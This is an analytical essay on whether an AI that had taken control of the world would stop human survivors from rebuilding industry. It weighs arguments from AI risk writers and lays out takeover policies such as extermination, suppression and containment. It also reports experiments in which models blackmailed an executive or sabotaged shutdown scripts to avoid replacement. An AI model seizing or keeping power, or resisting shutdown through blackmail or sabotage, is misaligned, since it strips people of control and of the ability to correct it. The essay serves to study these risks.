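# Would an AI in Control Have to Stop Humans From Rebuilding Technology?

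## The argument and what it assumes

Even a terrible nuclear war or pandemic ends, because the weapons run out or the infection runs short of people to infect. Whoever is left can then start to rebuild. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, makes this point in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, citing the fact that humans have outlived every disaster so far and careful modelling that suggests many would outlive even a global nuclear war.

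An artificial intelligence (AI) that had taken control of the world would differ from other disasters because it would still be there afterwards. It could watch the survivors and keep interfering for as long as it had a reason to. Some people who worry about AI think it would always have a reason, because industry could one day give the survivors a second AI or dangerous weapons. They conclude that even an AI that had left people alive would never let them get their factories and power stations back. We call this the rebuilding argument.

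Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. AI systems that sought power would try to stop people, perhaps with more intelligence than the people opposing them. Carlsmith grants that germs and computer viruses are closer to the AI case because they are good at copying themselves, but they can't plan. On AISafety.info, *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can’t deal with?* adds that a powerful AI with the wrong aims would want the consequences of its actions to be permanent. Another page on the site, *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, extends the contrast to nature: forests can reclaim a bombed city, but not if an AI is still there, using the energy and materials that forests need.

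A catastrophe is unrecoverable if humanity can never afterwards regain control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: everyone dies; people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a civilisation with a future; or people survive, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose any real say over where the world goes. The rebuilding argument is mainly about the second outcome. An AI that holds power for ever takes away people's say whatever it lets them build, so the argument isn't needed to show that such an AI would be a calamity. The argument does affect how survivors would live and whether they might regain control by slowly rebuilding industry.

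### Misalignment, takeover and instrumental convergence

The argument begins with an AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this can happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI systems partly with rewards that only approximate what they want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to earn them. Rewards also reinforce behaviour without revealing the aims behind it, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour after deployment. Rendall and colleagues think early signs of misalignment are already visible in systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward. Their evidence includes an investigation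 by METR, an independent evaluator, of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

A misaligned AI has to take over before it is in control. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they get it through deals with humans that they then largely keep. Here, "the controlling AI" means the system, or several systems acting together, that took over, and "the survivors" means the people still alive afterwards, whether a few thousand or several billion.

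The argument assumes that some people would survive a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would cause human extinction in roughly a quarter of cases and kill about 35% of people in the rest, for an expected toll of about half of everyone now living. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these figures are only rough guesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied AI alignment for two decades. *The Problem* (2025) reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. If they are right, there will probably be no survivors, whereas there usually will be some if Greenblatt is nearer the truth.

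An AI could have reason to want power even if power is no part of its final aim. Suppose it aims only to prove theorems or to make paperclips. It will prove more theorems, or make more paperclips, if it keeps running, has more machines, and has nobody around who can interfere. Its reason to want these things is instrumental, meaning that they help it achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final aims have reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis about intermediate goals that are useful for nearly every final goal in a wide range of situations.

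MIRI illustrates the idea with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options because that is how to win at chess, not because it hates the opponent. On this view, an AI pursuing a goal in the physical world would similarly treat people as possible obstacles.

Carlsmith speaks of incentives to gain power and to maintain it, and the two can come apart. Most of the writing on AI risk is about gaining power, since that is the part people might still prevent. The rebuilding argument is wholly about maintaining it. An AI could have had excellent reasons to seize control from eight billion people with armies and data centres, and much weaker reasons to worry about the farming villages that are left. (Instrumental convergence has its critics too, and the next section comes to them.)

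### Soares on the second superintelligence

The best-known source for the idea that people would remain a threat is a short post by Nate Soares of MIRI, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares answers the narrow question of why a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at practically everything, would kill people rather than leave them alone if it was indifferent to them.

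Most of Soares's answer is about resources. Living things contain energy that an AI could use, and if the AI encloses the sun to collect its output, the Earth freezes even if the AI never considered people. He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on resources, which is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another. People by themselves may stand no chance against the AI, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem". The AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next, or it could get rid of the people, which Soares expects to be easier. He adds in a footnote that getting rid of them would also be easier than watching them all.

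MIRI repeats the point under the heading of competition for control. People could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and if the first can easily get rid of all rivals permanently, it probably will.

Both versions are arguments that an AI would exterminate people, not that it would keep them alive and poor. In the discussion under the post, a commenter objected that it was misleading to tell people they would die if the likelier outcome was survival with a small share of the universe. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be "shackled forever to a low tech level", but he gave that outcome a low probability. The rebuilding argument borrows Soares's reasoning to predict that outcome, while Soares himself expects people to be dead.

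The rebuilding argument is therefore a fallback, the part of Soares's reasoning that still applies if the AI for some reason leaves people alive. The closest thing to a direct statement of it is an aside in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk had argued that killing nearly everyone would be very hard, because many people live in remote and harsh places, and that an AI might not bother to hunt them down. The page agrees that these people would pose no threat, "at least as long as they didn’t start rebuilding human civilization". It doesn't develop this point, and goes on to argue that the AI's own industrial growth would kill the survivors anyway.

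The fallback argument needs a claim about time that the original does not. Soares has in mind a humanity that has just built a superintelligence and presumably still has the chip factories, data centres and researchers that made it possible, so it is dangerous immediately. Survivors of a takeover may have lost all of these, in which case they would be dangerous only after rebuilding, which could take years or centuries.

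The argument also has to explain why any humans are still alive. If killing everyone is the easiest way to remove the threat, an AI that hasn't done so must have had a reason, and that reason will affect what it does next. It may care about people a little, which would give it some reason not to keep them in permanent poverty. It may need their labour, and then it may need their factories too. It may have been unable to find them all, in which case it can't suppress the ones it missed. Or it may have judged them harmless, which suits the rebuilding argument best because that judgement could change once someone gets a generator running. A defender of the argument therefore can't just suppose that some people survive and assume the AI is otherwise exactly the one Soares described.

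### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI takes control of the world and keeps it.
2. Some people survive and are able to act.
3. The AI has aims that something in the future could set back.
4. If nothing stopped them, the survivors could in time build a rival AI, or weapons able to do the controlling AI serious harm.
5. Stopping the survivors early would cost the AI less than facing them later.
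6. So the AI stops them.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a catastrophe story is not evidence for the whole story. Their warning is useful here because the early steps are much easier to believe than the later ones.

Premise 1 is mostly stipulation, since the question only arises after a takeover. But it also has an unstated assumption that the AI is self-sufficient, meaning it can keep its own power supply, chips and machines going without human labour. An AI that isn't self-sufficient would ruin itself by closing human industry. "Reasons to leave human industry alone" covers that case.

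Premise 2 requires more than survival. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. People in a shelter would not build a chip factory, so the AI would not have to stop them. The section "Whether survivors would have room to rebuild" covers whether there would be land, materials and a bearable climate.

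Premise 3 is about motive. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with something has a lot that survivors could spoil a century from now, but an AI that cares only about finishing some task this week has nothing they could spoil by then. The section "Which AIs would have the motive" covers which kinds of AI fall into each group.

Premise 4 contains two claims, that survivors could regain dangerous technology fairly quickly and that they would then be a danger to the AI. The first could be true without the second if the AI had spent the same years advancing. "How soon survivors could build AI or serious weapons" covers the first claim, and "How much danger rebuilding would pose to the AI" covers the second.

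Premise 4, the danger, looks like the weakest part of the argument because it is in tension with premise 1. Greenblatt mentions that killing most people might help an AI hold on to power if its takeover had stopped short of total dominance, since people would then still threaten it slightly. Such an AI has the most to fear from survivors, but its control is also the least secure. More complete control makes premise 1 more plausible at the expense of premise 4. The argument therefore needs an AI that is strong enough to police a planet but could still be seriously harmed by people who have only just relearned how to make transistors. These requirements don't contradict each other, because Soares's worry was about a second superintelligence rather than human armies. Once running, it might improve itself quickly and so wouldn't stay as weak as the people who made it. But a defender of the argument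 has to show that it could catch up fast enough with an AI that had an enormous head start.

Premise 5 is a comparison, and it helps to write it down. Let *c* be everything that stopping the survivors costs the AI, including whatever it would have gained from their industry. Let *L* be its loss if the survivors did their worst, and let *d* be the amount by which stopping them lowers the probability of that loss. Then stopping them is worthwhile when

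*c* < *d* × *L*.

Even if *L* is huge, the right-hand side may be tiny if the survivors had almost no chance of success to begin with, because *d* is then tiny. "What happened when victors tried to stop an enemy rebuilding" covers what such efforts have required of people and how well they worked. The section on reasons to leave human industry alone covers what the AI would give up, and "Comparing the five policies by cost and risk" puts numbers into the comparison.

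### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Step 6 leaves it open what the AI stops the survivors from doing, and a lot turns on this.

Under the strong conclusion, the AI permits no industry, so there is no electricity grid or machine shop, and humanity farms by hand for as long as the AI lasts. Under the weak conclusion, the AI forbids only rival AIs and weapons that could hurt it. Survivors might have railways, refrigerators and hospitals, and might go for generations without trying to build anything forbidden.

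If all five premises are true, they support the weak conclusion, that the AI would stop humans from building rival AIs. The strong conclusion, that it would also stop them from building things that don't threaten it, such as refrigerators, needs another premise. Either the AI couldn't identify the dangerous parts of industry and stop only those, or doing so would take more resources or be riskier than stopping everything.

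If the AI already forbids advanced chips and certain weapons, then *c* in the inequality is the extra loss from forbidding all the rest, and *d* is only the extra safety. The first bans already provide most of the safety, so someone who accepts every premise could reasonably stop at the weak conclusion.

The extra premise does have some support. Electric power, precision tools and trained engineers are useful for nearly everything, including the things the AI wants to prevent, and a society that has them could build a rival AI sooner than one that doesn't. People who knew about the ban would also have good reason to hide what they were doing. The strength of these points depends on how well an AI could tell a dairy from a chip factory, and on whether people could hide a chip factory inside a dairy.

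### Five policies

The two conclusions are about what the AI would forbid. Its full range of choices is wider, and five policies cover most of it.

| Policy | What the AI does | What survivors could have |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | Kills all survivors | Nothing |
| Blanket suppression | Lets survivors live but stops any return of industry | Farming and handicrafts |
| Containment | Watches survivors and stops only what could threaten it, such as advanced chips and certain weapons | Industry up to the limit the AI sets |
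| Neglect | Neither watches survivors nor acts on what they do | Whatever they can manage on what the AI leaves them |
| Tolerance | Lets human industry run, because it gains from it or gives some weight to people | A working industrial economy |

The strong conclusion predicts blanket suppression. Containment is enough for the weak one.

Containment and tolerance might look much alike to the people living under them, since the factories stay open in both cases. A containing AI has no reason to bother closing them, whereas a tolerant AI would lose something it values if they closed.

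An AI that means to act when people start rebuilding has to keep watch for it, so its policy is containment with a generous limit. The remark on AISafety.info about people who pose no threat until they start rebuilding therefore describes containment, though it sounds like neglect followed by a change of mind. A neglectful AI doesn't keep watch and accepts the risk of not doing so. Neglect could still be fatal to humans, since MIRI suggests that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat, even if the AI never aimed to harm anyone. If survivors did keep a liveable planet, though, neglect would give them the best chance of one day recovering control of their own future.

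Indifference, giving no weight to what happens to people, is an attitude rather than an action, so it is not on the list, although people often talk as if it were something an AI might do. The same indifference can lead to different actions. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared humanity to ants living where somebody plans a hydroelectric scheme. The engineer floods the anthill without malice. The same engineer, equally indifferent, leaves alone the anthills on the way to work and poisons the ants that get into the switchgear.

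An indifferent AI would choose the same way, by weighing the effort and resources each policy would take against what it would gain. It might exterminate, suppress, contain or neglect people, or even tolerate human factories if they supplied something it needed. Indifference rules out only tolerating people for their own sake. So Soares and the objector he imagines can both start with an AI that cares nothing for people, yet Soares expects it to kill everyone and the objector expects it to leave them alone. They disagree about how much trouble people would cause it and how much it would save by removing them.

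## Which AIs would have the motive

An indifferent AI would keep survivors from rebuilding their technology only under four conditions. It has to be able to do without the survivors' factories, and it has to care about what happens decades from now. It must rule alone or agree with whoever shares its power. For the suppression to last, it must also survive with its aims intact. If any of these conditions is missing, the rebuilding argument fails, and it fails in a different way for each.

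### An AI that still needs human industry

An AI could take control before it was self-sufficient. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* notes that an AI could rule without any robots by enslaving people. The post names chip factories as the main obstacle to self-sufficiency and says the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. It guesses, without giving a calculation, that this might take around a year.

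In a more careful estimate, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking work. At that rate, an AI whose robots could do a thousandth of the necessary work would need about ten years to be able to do all of it, since ten doublings multiply capacity by roughly a thousand. Starting from a tenth, it would need between three and four years. Both periods begin only when the first factory can run without people, so they don't give a date. A takeover that wrecked the factories supplying the robots' parts would also slow the growth.

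An AI that still needed human workers would want people to rebuild technology. If it won a destructive war but lost the electricity grid, it would send people back to the power stations. It would also be at its most vulnerable, because people can live without electricity for a while and data centres can't. So the AI would fear people most during the years when it most needed their work, and it could do little about that except guard the factories and watch the engineers.

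Dependence postpones the motive rather than removing it for good. But it changes the situation in which the motive would arise. By the time the AI had enough robots, the survivors would already have working industry, which the AI had helped them restore. It would then have to dismantle that industry, which is a different job from keeping farmers away from generators. (It might also still gain something from human output, which "Reasons to leave human industry alone" takes up.)

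### An AI that cares only about the near future

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk, and so would watching farming villages to stop them from rebuilding technology.

Most aims are less extreme, and a discount factor can represent the cases in between. Call it *γ*: the value the AI gives to something a year away, as a fraction of the value it gives to the same thing now. If survivors couldn't do any harm for *t* years, suppressing them today is worthwhile only when

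*c* < *d* × *γ*^*t* × *L*.

If the threat is fifty years away, an AI with an annual discount factor of *γ* = 0.99 still gives the loss about 61% of the weight it would give an immediate one. With *γ* = 0.9, the weight falls to about half of one percent, so suppression would have to take about 1/200 of the resources to be as worthwhile as it would be against an immediate threat.

The best-known formal work on power-seeking has the same restriction. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. They also conjectured that the best policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes this conjecture as applying when the discount factor *γ* is close to 1, meaning that the agents are very patient.

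A defender can reply that an AI which has taken over the world is probably patient, because taking over is a long and risky investment. That seems generally right, but there are exceptions. Thorstad repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Such an AI might seize control to complete an urgent task and have no use for it afterwards. Whether an AI would still need control depends largely on its exact aim. An AI that wants a wall to be painted can stop once the job is done, while one that wants the wall to stay blue has to keep protecting it from vandals.

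### Several AIs

A takeover might leave two or more AIs in power. The post on robotic infrastructure suggests that an AI would probably take over one country first, which would give other AIs time to take over others.

If the AIs agreed to act together, they would have a shared reason to keep newcomers out. But as in a cartel, each member would have an incentive to cheat. Each would have to police its own territory, while all of them would share the resulting safety. A member that quietly let its humans run factories would avoid the work of policing them and gain their output. The members would have to watch one another as well as the people.

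If rival AIs didn't reach an agreement, people could be useful to them. Robots are better workers in the long run, but an AI in a close contest might want every workshop it could get, including human ones. It might also arm people in a rival's territory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expect an AI to trade and cooperate only while that brings it more than force would. Competition between AIs makes cooperation with humans more likely, since using force on humans leaves an AI with less to use against its rival. But the same contest could kill a great many people, and the winner could turn to suppression afterwards.

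Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related conclusion formally. The usefulness of power predicts a good deal about how agents will behave when they have a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It predicts much less in a world of many powers, where seeking more is risky and means giving up other things the agent wants. Tarsney also leaves open when one agent's search for power becomes a reason to disempower others. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and won't give way.

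### An AI that breaks down, changes its aims or leaves

Suppression that ends after eighty years is terrible for the people who live under it, but humanity can recover from it. The claim that survivors would never get their industry back is true only if the AI stays in control for as long as there are people. If the AI has the same chance *h* of losing control each year, its chance of keeping control for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Its chance of keeping control for a thousand years is 37% if *h* is one in a thousand, and about one in 23,000 if *h* is one in a hundred.

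Nobody knows what *h* would be. An AI can keep copies of itself in many places and repair them, which no human government could do, so *h* might be tiny and keep falling. But the copies can also diverge, which would again leave several AIs. An eventual breakdown would undermine the claim of "never", but an AI that expects to fail one day can still have a strong motive to suppress people until then.

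A change of aims would be different, because the new aims might give the AI no reason to suppress anyone. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its aims. The usual view is that it does, because an agent that wants paperclips, for example, will get fewer of them if it stops wanting them. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

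A critic quoted in the online discussion of the paper answers with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and her choice will prevent it.

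The critic seems to be right about the kind of AI that matters here. An AI that plans ahead and judges the future by its present aims will press the button. Southan does not really dispute that, and says in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it. The paper claims only that dropping the goal isn't *irrational*, and makes no prediction about what an AI would do. It also covers only deliberate changes. Whether an AI could prevent its goals from drifting accidentally over several centuries is an engineering question.

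The AI might also leave Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that computers may be easier to cool in space and sunlight easier to collect in the asteroid belt. They add that this wouldn't protect the Earth, because an AI with plenty of resources elsewhere would still take Earth's resources whenever it gained more than it used up in taking them. A departing AI could likewise leave something behind to guard the survivors if doing so took few enough resources. If it left nothing behind, its policy would be neglect.

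### A formal model of an AI that takes what it can use

Even if an AI meets all four conditions, there is still a step from having aims to removing threats. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made one of the first attempts to prove a step of this kind mathematically.

The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and having more resources makes more actions possible. The agent picks the plan with the highest total value, which is the sum of how much it values the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it values that region the same whatever happens there. People live in one region. Would an agent that is indifferent to that region leave it alone?

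The proofs of the three theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but eventually generate more than that.

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't get in the way of its best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. (Leaving the region alone may be just as good.)
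2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The second result survives if the agent cares a little about the region. Let *u* be the best the agent can do elsewhere without outside resources, and let Δ*u* be the most that the state of the region could matter to it. If the resources allow a result elsewhere worth more than *u* + Δ*u*, every best plan still takes resources from the region.

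In a toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, which destroys the digit and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. If there are initially enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every digit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. If it does care about that region, it still changes it, turning digits into 1s and burning what it can't use, until at most one 0 is left.

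Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to ignore people must show that the Earth's resources aren't worth collecting. They think this is implausible because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument about resources is hard to fault, given its assumptions. It supports the rebuilding argument much less, because an agent that strips a region bare leaves no survivors to suppress. Their model also leaves out the danger from a rival. One region can affect another only by changing what resources the agent has, so nothing people build in their own region can hurt the agent elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model handles other powerful agents and self-preservation only crudely, and they suggest a change in which the agent loses the ability to act if certain regions enter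 certain states.

With that patch, someone could add "the survivors have a rival AI" to the model's fatal states. The agent would then prevent it whenever it expected to lose less by preventing it than by allowing it. But adding that state assumes premise 4, that survivors could become dangerous, so the proof can't support that premise.

The model also assumes all four conditions, so its theorems are about an AI that already meets them. Its agent stands outside the universe and doesn't need a power station to keep running. It values only the final state, so it is as patient as an agent can be. It has no partners or competitors, and it never breaks down or changes its mind.

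### Objections to the step from aims to threats

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. In the same way, an AI might be safer without human industry and still have better things to do than prevent it.

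To test how much instrumental reasons can establish on their own, Gallow supposes that nobody knows anything about the AI's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that, in any single decision, the AI is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. In realistic decisions with *n* options, each option has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen. This gives each of the five policies, including tolerance, at least a 1 in 16 chance.

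Random desires still produce some biases. The AI leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow doesn't think any of these makes removing people likely. Human resistance might be unpredictable, so attacking people could leave more to chance than leaving them alone. The bias towards more choices can also work against survival, since it favours playing Russian roulette if that is the only way to get another choice. And an action can be more likely than the alternatives but still unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are unlikely.

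Control weakens part of this. An AI that already runs the planet has little to fear from resistance, so suppressing survivors might well leave less to chance than letting them build. The larger doubt is about the random draw, since Gallow assumes that how much the AI likes one complete version of the future is independent of how much it likes any other. The AI is then as likely to value farming villages for their own sake as to dislike them, and those likes and dislikes easily outweigh instrumental reasons. An AI that cared only about paperclips would instead consider two futures with equally many paperclips equally good, and survivors would matter to it only through their effect on the number of paperclips.

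A commenter on a forum complained that Gallow's models don't include the sorts of action that instrumental convergence is about. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every model rather than a particular one. That is fair, but results that hold for every decision can't use what is special about an AI deciding whether to stop humans from rebuilding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries another way to avoid the limits of Gallow's results. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that human override is a disadvantage to the agent, and it assumes nothing about how goals are distributed. The argument, if it works, applies best to an AI that people can still switch off, because survivors without electricity have no veto yet and could only gain one later.

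Thorstad's objection is about degree. Money is useful for nearly everything and most people want some, but few rob banks for it, because they value other things too. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly points out that an AI may have many goals, so a means that serves one may harm another. A takeover would answer much of this objection, since the AI would have shown that it will disempower people. But an AI that wanted power enough to take it wouldn't necessarily want a little more safety enough to keep billions of people from having refrigerators.

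Tarsney offers the most support, but his result also limits how much the AI would give up for extra safety. He shows that absolute power is at least as good as any other position for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A controlling AI already has nearly absolute power. If absolute power would be only slightly better, it is worth only a small sacrifice, so the AI would suppress industry if that required almost no sacrifice and might not otherwise. The exception would be an AI that finds most futures acceptable and a few terrible. Tarsney notes that such an agent particularly wants protection from the worst outcomes, and defeat by a rival could be one of them.

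An AI's aims can give it an instrumental reason to remove threats, but predicting whether they will requires some knowledge of what the AI wants and how large the threat is. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion and calls for empirical work on the desires that future systems are likely to have.

### Experiments on resisting replacement

The closest experiments test whether current models resist being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) placed sixteen models from several developers in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model handles the company's email and has been given a harmless business goal. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair.

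| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers also varied the models' reasons for acting. Some models blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement but had no conflict over goals. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the blackmail stopped. The models' beliefs about the situation mattered too. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

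Later replications found the behaviour easy to change. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) ran the blackmail scenario on ten models and found an average blackmail rate of about 39%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the models could report their concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this test. This may be due to better training, or partly to newer models being better at recognising a famous test.

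Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, used a simpler set-up in which a model works through maths problems and learns that a script will shut the computer down before it finishes. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been trying to finish their work rather than to survive. Schlatter and colleagues still found some resistance in other models under explicit instructions.

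Finishing the work is an instrumental reason, so these results give some support to the idea that a model with a dull task may act against whatever would interrupt it. They provide very little evidence about an AI already in control. The executive could end the model's run within hours, whereas survivors would be decades from threatening anyone. Suppression would also require watching a whole planet permanently, while blackmail took one email. Gomez's result also suggests that the available alternatives matter a great deal, and a controlling AI would have far more of them than a model with only an inbox and a few hours before shutdown.

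## Whether survivors would have room to rebuild

An AI can stop people from rebuilding only if some survive and have somewhere to build. The AI's own factories could make the planet unliveable within years or decades, even if it had no interest in people. Many writers think it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone, and they may well be right about a deliberate attack.

### Why killing everyone would be hard

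The forecasters who thought an AI might not bother with remote populations were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, about the population of a large village. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes one participant who described the difficulty of killing enough people to meet that threshold as perhaps the most common argument against extinction in the tournament.

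A 2025 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, reached a similar view. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they set out to see whether they could prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and the collapse of civilisation didn't count. They examined three threats:

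- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and too spread out, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.
- **Disease.** The team did consider this a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.
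- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. A deliberate effort to heat the planet much further might not.

The team concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse.

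The obstacles RAND describes mainly apply to an AI that hasn't yet taken over. An AI already in control would have overcome most of them. It would control the physical systems and have nobody left to hide from, and if it were self-sufficient, it wouldn't need people's help either. Only its objective would still be in doubt.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could similarly gain control by killing relatively few people, then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. One reader replied that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. That's a fair defence of the study, but whether survivors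 could rebuild depends on what happens after an AI gains control.

Vermeer adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three threats they examined, but an AI's industrial growth wasn't one of them.

### How much heat the Earth can take

AISafety.info replies that people in remote places would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI was doing. An AI in control could keep doubling its industry, much faster than people have ever doubled theirs, until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. It might cover the Earth with infrastructure and scorch it with waste heat, or it might chill the planet almost to absolute zero because computers can run more efficiently in the cold. People couldn't survive either outcome. They can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and an AI that had no use for them would have no particular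 reason to keep the Earth within that range.

The heat is easy to estimate. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and people now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) on average. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight for each square metre of its surface, according to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), which comes to about 122,000 terawatts for the whole planet. Human energy use is therefore about one part in 6,000 of what the sun provides. (The global warming we have now comes from greenhouse gases, which trap the sun's heat, and hardly at all from the heat of burning the fuel.)

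Six doublings of energy use would take it to 1,280 terawatts, just over 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. One per cent of that sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, which by the usual central estimate would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. The heat from six doublings of energy use would therefore warm it by a little under 2 °C, which is serious but something people could live with.

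The Earth can get rid of only so much heat. It sheds heat by radiating it into space, and normally a warmer surface radiates more. But warming also puts more water vapour into the air, which blocks the outgoing radiation. Eventually the outflow stops rising, however hot the surface gets. If the planet takes in more heat than this maximum, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. Climate scientists call this a runaway greenhouse.

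*The Runaway Greenhouse* puts the maximum at around 300 watts per square metre. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a paper on planets heated from within by tides, cites a later calculation of about 282, which further studies have broadly confirmed. It also notes that a planet must radiate away heat released inside it, just as it must radiate away the sunlight it absorbs. The same is true of heat from machines. Since the Earth already absorbs 240 watts per square metre, it has room for roughly another 42 to 60.

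| Doublings of today's energy use | Energy use | Heat added per square metre | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.04 watts | Too small to notice |
| 6 | 1,280 terawatts | 2.5 watts | A little under 2 °C of warming |
| 8 | 5,120 terawatts | 10 watts | Perhaps 8 °C of warming |
| 10 | 20,480 terawatts | 40 watts | Close to a runaway greenhouse |

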